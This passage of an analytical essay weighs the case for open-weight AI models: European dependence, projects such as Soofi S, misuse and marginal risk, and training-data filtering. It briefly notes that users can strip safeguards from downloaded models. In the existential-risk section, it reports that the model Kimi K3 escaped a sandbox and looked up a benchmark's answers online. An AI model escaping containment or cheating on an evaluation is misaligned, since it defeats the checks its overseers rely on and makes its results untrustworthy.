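Large technology companies also gain from open weights, as an industry letter from July 2026 shows. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reports that Microsoft gathered 235 companies behind the letter, which favoured open weights. NVIDIA and Amazon signed, and OpenAI joined later. The signatories argued that a few closed models would weaken competition and leave critical technology in the hands of a few providers. Schuhmann and his co-authors had made the same argument in 2023, and the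 version of their petition on openPetition named Microsoft, OpenAI and Google as the corporations whose monopoly they feared.

Microsoft and Amazon rent out the servers on which many people run AI models, and NVIDIA makes the chips. When a customer moves from a closed model to an open one, these companies can still get paid. Open weights take power away from a firm that sells access to a model, but some of that power may move to the firms that sell computing. Juijn and colleagues say the EU relies entirely on American companies for its cloud infrastructure, and the chips in its public supercomputers come mostly from NVIDIA. Running a downloaded model on a server rented from an American company gives users much less independence than running it on their own computer.

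Developers can also stop releasing weights. According to the Centre for Future Generations, Meta publishes some models to make AI cheap and undercut its closed competitors, but keeps its most advanced ones private. If publishing stopped being useful to Meta, it would have little reason to continue. Users would keep the models they had, but those would fall further behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind a month later.

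Most of the leading open models now come from China. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights, and that Chinese companies had built seven of those. Singapore bases its national AI programme on Alibaba's Qwen. The Centre for Future Generations warns that Europe would swap one dependency for another if it adopted Chinese models uncritically.

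The two dependencies are not equally bad, though. A Chinese developer cannot switch off a copy of its open model in Munich or raise the price of running it, and if the copy runs on local machines, the developer does not have to see what people type into it. Europe would still depend on China for the next model, and on the developer's choices in training this one. Ermisch (2026), in *AI made in Germany*, points out that users of DeepSeek cannot know what may have been censored, because the training data is not public. Publishing the data, as LAION asks, would help them find out.

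### What Europe is building

On 3 June 2026, nine days before the order against Anthropic, the European Commission presented a plan to reduce the EU's dependence on foreign technology. *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026) describes two proposed laws, one on chips and one on cloud computing and AI, along with a strategy for open source and a roadmap for the energy sector.

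Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) lists 120 billion euros for semiconductors, 200 billion for data centres by 2036, 100 billion for cloud computing, AI and very large computing sites, and 2 billion over seven years for open source. Most of these are targets for money the Commission hopes to mobilise, and they may overlap. If they are simply added together, open source gets about half a percent of the total. The Commission appears to agree with the critics that Europe's main shortage is in chips and computing power. Schuhmann's petition also asked for computing power, so the plan is closer to his remedy than open source's small share suggests.

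The German language model Soofi S is a much smaller project, and it is open in nearly the sense LAION intended. Six research institutes and two start-ups developed it with about 20 million euros from the economics ministry. They trained it in a Deutsche Telekom computing centre in Munich on up to 1,024 GPUs, about a hundredth of the number in the petition. Ermisch reports that the weights, training data and methods are public, and that Soofi S did better than similar models on German-language tasks. Companies can run it on their own hardware for work such as analysing contracts, and nobody abroad can block their access.

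Jörg Bienert, who speaks for the project, described the American order as a wake-up call. He had supported LAION's letter in 2023 as head of the German AI Association, but this personal link does not show that Schuhmann's campaign led to the model.

Soofi S shows that a European consortium can build a useful model and publish everything needed to recreate it, but not that Europe can keep up with Anthropic or Moonshot. The think tank Centre for Future Generations estimated that Mistral, the French company it calls Europe's leading developer, was 6 to 12 months behind the best American and Chinese systems. Mistral's models also cost more to use.

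The think tank wants European governments and public bodies to become customers of several European developers of open-weight models, using some of the roughly 2 trillion euros they spend on goods and services each year. It would not require them to choose an open model where a closed one is much better, because poor public services could turn people against the effort.

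## Does openness put dangerous tools in the wrong hands?

The main objection to Schuhmann's position is that nobody can take a downloaded model away from someone who uses it to break into computers or make fake pornography, just as nobody can take it away from a hospital or a ministry. He has several replies.

Schuhmann thinks most people are decent and will use the same tools for defence. In the interview with Smith, he cited computer viruses as a precedent. Despite alarming warnings in the 1990s, they never swamped the internet. He thought this was because most users had a strong interest in keeping it safe.

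### How much harm can a few people do?

This argument depends on how many users are hostile and how much harm each one can do. In an invented example, if 10 million people download a model and one in 100,000 is hostile, there are 100 hostile users. That share is far smaller than the 10 to 30 percent that Schuhmann expects a pessimist to assume. If each of them uses the model to steal €10,000, the total loss is €1 million, or 10 cents per user, and the benefits to everyone else would easily outweigh it.

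Suppose defenders stop 99 of the 100, but the last one disables a power grid and causes €10 billion of damage. The loss is €1,000 per user, although there are no more hostile people than before. Schuhmann could therefore be right about human nature and still be wrong about releasing a model. Whether release is a mistake depends on how much harm one person can do and whether everyone else can use the same tool to prevent it.

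*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) examines when publishing a technology helps defenders more than attackers. It uses a framework by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, in which publication matters less if attackers would get the knowledge anyway. Publication favours defenders if many people will work on a fix, the fix solves the problem, and it easily reaches everyone who needs it. Alan Chan, one of the paper's co-authors, had interviewed Schuhmann for The Inside View earlier that year.

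Ordinary software such as Linux does well on all these points. Seger and colleagues expected AI to favour attackers more as models became more capable, though they called this conclusion tentative.

Computer viruses are therefore close to the best case for Schuhmann's argument. Biology is much less favourable, because no automatic update can protect people from a new pathogen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), guided by over 100 experts, cites a study that found attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. Society has other defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, but we have little concrete evidence of how well most of them would work against AI-related threats.

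Schuhmann proposes strengthening people's defences in general. He told Altitude Accelerator that the risks people can foresee now will not be the ones they face in a year, so it makes more sense to give them powerful tools than to write rules against each danger. This is a good argument against relying on a fixed list of dangers, but it works only where the tools help the defenders.

### The magic wand and the cancer cure

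Smith asked whether a public AI supercomputer would be like fighting gun violence with more guns. Schuhmann replied that a weapon is designed to cause damage, while an AI model is "more like a magic wand". The distinction is a good reason not to ban AI, since a ban would also deprive society of the benefits, but it is little help in deciding who should have access to AI models. A virus sample in a research laboratory isn't designed as a weapon either, and Schuhmann's own petition uses biological laboratories as the model for risky AI research.

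He also wants critics to consider the harm of holding AI back. He asked Smith to imagine an AI that could cure cancer within five years but had a 0.001 percent chance of causing a disaster. He didn't say how bad the disaster would be, but if it killed all 8.2 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths would be about 82,000 (0.001 percent of 8.2 billion). Cancer kills roughly 10 million people a year. If the cure prevented all those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to about 120 times as many deaths as the expected toll of the disaster.

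The break-even risk is about 0.12 percent, because 10 million is 0.12 percent of 8.2 billion. Speaking to Altitude Accelerator, Schuhmann supposed that AI might bring the cure three years earlier, which would raise the break-even risk to about 0.37 percent.

The result depends almost entirely on the 0.001 percent figure, which Schuhmann made up for the example. Nobody can measure the risk of a disaster that precisely. Someone who thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 0.001 percent or 1 percent should use the average, about 0.5 percent. That gives 41 million expected deaths, more than cancer causes in four years.

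The calculation also leaves out the future generations who would never be born if a disaster killed everyone. Anyone who gives those lives much weight will accept far less risk. Developers would also take this risk again with each new model. If each release carried an independent 0.12 percent risk, the chance of at least one disaster in 100 releases would be about 11 percent.

A closed laboratory could also use the AI to find the cure, then publish the cure and keep the weights private. Schuhmann, whose sister died of cancer at 46, feared that a company would offer only "super expensive injections". That is a real danger, but governments can negotiate or regulate drug prices even if the model stays closed. To justify releasing the weights, he would need to show that outside researchers would find the cure sooner, or that the laboratory would not share it.

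Schuhmann told Smith that he could not weigh such a risk alone and that there had to be a democratic process. An open release usually involves no such process. If ten laboratories have similar models and nine consider them too dangerous to publish, the tenth can still publish its own and so decide for everyone.

### What a developer gives up

A developer cannot watch for abuse of a model running on other people's machines or correct a flaw there. People who have the weights can also remove the safeguards, which are the training and filters meant to stop the model from helping with harmful requests.

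Seger and colleagues concluded in 2023 that some future models would be too risky to open-source, "at least initially". They thought open release had done more good than harm until then, and that existing models probably weren't capable enough for the most extreme harms. For more dangerous models, they suggested a staged release or giving access only to selected researchers and auditors.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeats the warning that releasing a model is irreversible, now about much more capable models. Websites that host a model can take it down, which deters many casual abusers, but a determined person can find another copy. Many users have neither the skill nor the motive to remove safeguards.

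The skill needed to remove a model's safeguards offers limited protection, because one skilled team can publish the altered model for people without those skills to download (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*). The largest models still need a lot of computing power to run, which limits who can use them. The framework comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its own models, so closed competitors are not the only ones raising this concern.

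Schuhmann expects closed technology to leak or be copied anyway. As of December 2025 there was no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a closed model's weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, although AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. His case on copying is stronger, since open models have recently matched closed ones within months.

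A few months can still be useful if defenders get access first. Z.AI let vetted security partners test its model GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This gives some researchers the early start that Schuhmann wants without also giving it to attackers, but the company chooses the researchers.

### Compared with what?

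In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued that critics should measure marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds to what people could already do. An open model that only repeats dangerous information from Wikipedia adds little or no marginal risk.

Under Kapoor and colleagues' method, a researcher first names a threat and describes the existing risks and defences. The researcher then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, asks how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to seven studies of misuse, they found the analysis incomplete in six.

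They also assessed two threats themselves. They judged that open models added little to the risk of attackers automatically finding software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. For fake sexual images of real people, they found a considerable added risk. Open image generators can produce pictures of a particular person, take little skill to use once someone has adapted them, and run on an ordinary laptop. Schuhmann's decent majority is not much help here, because generating other images does not protect the victim.

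Later tests have not settled the size of the marginal risk. OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models for harmful uses and reported that even these versions did not reach its threshold for high capability. Critics ask for this kind of test, and the result favoured release. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still calls the added risk of open models over closed ones unclear, and Tse and colleagues found that most evaluations make no systematic comparison.

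The 2024 judgement about software flaws also relied on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence, which now looks less safe. On an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, Moonshot's Kimi K3 solved 33.3 percent of the tasks, and its successor, K3.1 Pro, solved 81 percent in October 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Exploiting a flaw is a different task from finding one, but the argument about defence has to account for abilities like these.

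DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent on Moonshot's test. K3.1 Pro added no new level of hacking ability beyond that model's, so its marginal risk on this measure was probably small, even though its hacking ability was far greater than K3's. If every developer compares a new model only with the best one already available, many small increases can add up to a large one without any single release looking unacceptable.

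### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training to avoid extending what freely available models could do. It succeeded on this test. A version trained with that material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, which would have put it ahead of DeepSeek's model. But the removal reduced the improvement over K3 by only about a sixth, and the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3.

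Filtering is attractive for open models because nobody can reactivate knowledge that a model never acquired. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it can be ten times as effective at preventing harmful retraining as safeguards added after training. Moonshot's cuts may not be this durable. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training on top, so the cuts probably applied only to the later training and did not remove what K3 had already learned.

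Even thorough filtering has gaps. A user can give the model a document containing the information that was filtered out, and researchers don't yet know which training material produces which abilities. Filters also miss some material, as LAION's did with the illegal images in LAION-5B.

Filtering can also weaken defenders, which is a difficulty for Schuhmann's argument. To find weaknesses in its own network, a hospital's security team needs a model with knowledge of attacks, while attackers can choose a different model. Filtering therefore seems better suited to knowledge that the general public rarely needs for defense, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous, than to software security, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

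### Existential risk

Some AI researchers fear that an advanced system could escape human control and kill or permanently disempower humanity. Schuhmann told Smith that he worried less about an AI "breaking out" than about disruption at work and the inequality that would follow if a few companies dominated the technology. But he thought that AI able to control humanoid robots could arrive within a decade and would bring its own risks.

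Schuhmann told Altitude Accelerator that people concerned with AI safety sometimes call him naive. He traces the disagreement to beliefs about human nature. He said people who see the world as dangerous prioritize avoiding mistakes, which leads to control and eventually to a surveillance state. His example was Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who left Google and began warning about AI's dangers. As Schuhmann recalled from a Hinton lecture, Hinton wanted people who passed off AI-generated content as real to be punished like counterfeiters. Schuhmann thought this would require an internet police to hunt down schoolchildren. He wanted fraud to carry the same penalty with or without AI.

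That is a reasonable objection to Hinton's proposal, but it does not address the fear of losing control. If an AI system pursues goals its users never gave it, their good intentions may not help. Schuhmann would need to argue that openness makes such a system easier to understand and correct, or at least no more likely to appear.

The weaker claim has some support. Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their framework because they found no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes it worse. The evidence could change as models improve. In August 2026, Kimi K3 drew scrutiny after it escaped a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and looked up a benchmark's answers online. A closed model might do the same, but its owner could correct or withdraw every copy it hosted.

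### The limits LAION accepts

Schuhmann's superpowers analogy suggests that everyone should have everything, but LAION's written proposals are more cautious. In the petition, Schuhmann and colleagues proposed secure laboratories where internationally recognised experts would carry out high-risk work under rules set by democratic institutions. The experts would study developments that, by broad scientific consensus, were likely to do serious harm, and prepare countermeasures in time.

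LAION repeated part of this idea in its April 2023 letter to the European Parliament, where it called for testing the highest-risk systems in a sandbox with "robust security controls". Schuhmann and his critics therefore agree that some work is too dangerous to do in the open.

The petition says that the results of safety research should be transparent, but it does not say whether the laboratory may withhold the weights of a model that its experts find too dangerous to publish. The laboratory could publish its findings without the weights, just as a biological laboratory may publish its findings about a dangerous virus without sending samples to anyone who asks. But in an interview on MLcon's site, from before the petition, Schuhmann wanted everyone who used a public supercomputer to release all their results, including models and datasets, under a fully open-source licence. If that rule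 also covered the secure laboratories, they would protect the public from a dangerous model only until they published it.

Tse and colleagues have a rule for this case. They would allow full release when the risk is broadly acceptable even after people modify the model, restrict or stage release when the risk is tolerable only with safeguards, and suspend it when a model crosses a red line. Schuhmann could accept this rule and still argue for opening most models, but he would have to drop the idea that openness is always the safer choice.

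### Pausing or pacing

The petition appeared during a dispute over an open letter that called for a pause in developing large AI models. Hahn's *Open-source AI* described the petition as a counterpoint because LAION wanted to speed up research. Schuhmann and his co-authors feared that companies and states would carry on "in the dark" during a pause. Schuhmann told Altitude Accelerator that China and Russia would not stop if the United States and Europe did. He also told Smith that companies like OpenAI would continue their research even if the law stopped them from releasing a new model.

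The American order against Anthropic in June 2026 showed that a government can quickly stop a company from offering a model. The harder part of Schuhmann's objection concerns what the company trains in private, and the order is not evidence that a government can see that.

Newer proposals try to address that problem. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would put evaluators inside laboratories, let the government block risky training, and require companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.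 Evaluators inside laboratories would make it harder to continue in secret, so this plan answers Schuhmann's objection better than the 2023 letter did, at least for companies subject to the law.

His argument about China still has force, because an American law would not bind Moonshot or Z.AI. But both companies have accepted some limits. Moonshot gave up part of its model's hacking ability, and Z.AI delayed the release of weights for safety checks. Moonshot was also under pressure from Washington, so caution may not have been its only motive. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern, because the risks cross borders once the weights are released. Those risks give China its own reason to cooperate.

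Open weights would make Amodei's waiting period hard to enforce. A regulator could check whether Anthropic was using its newest model to build the next one. But if Anthropic had published the weights, anyone with enough computing power could start using the model that way the same day.
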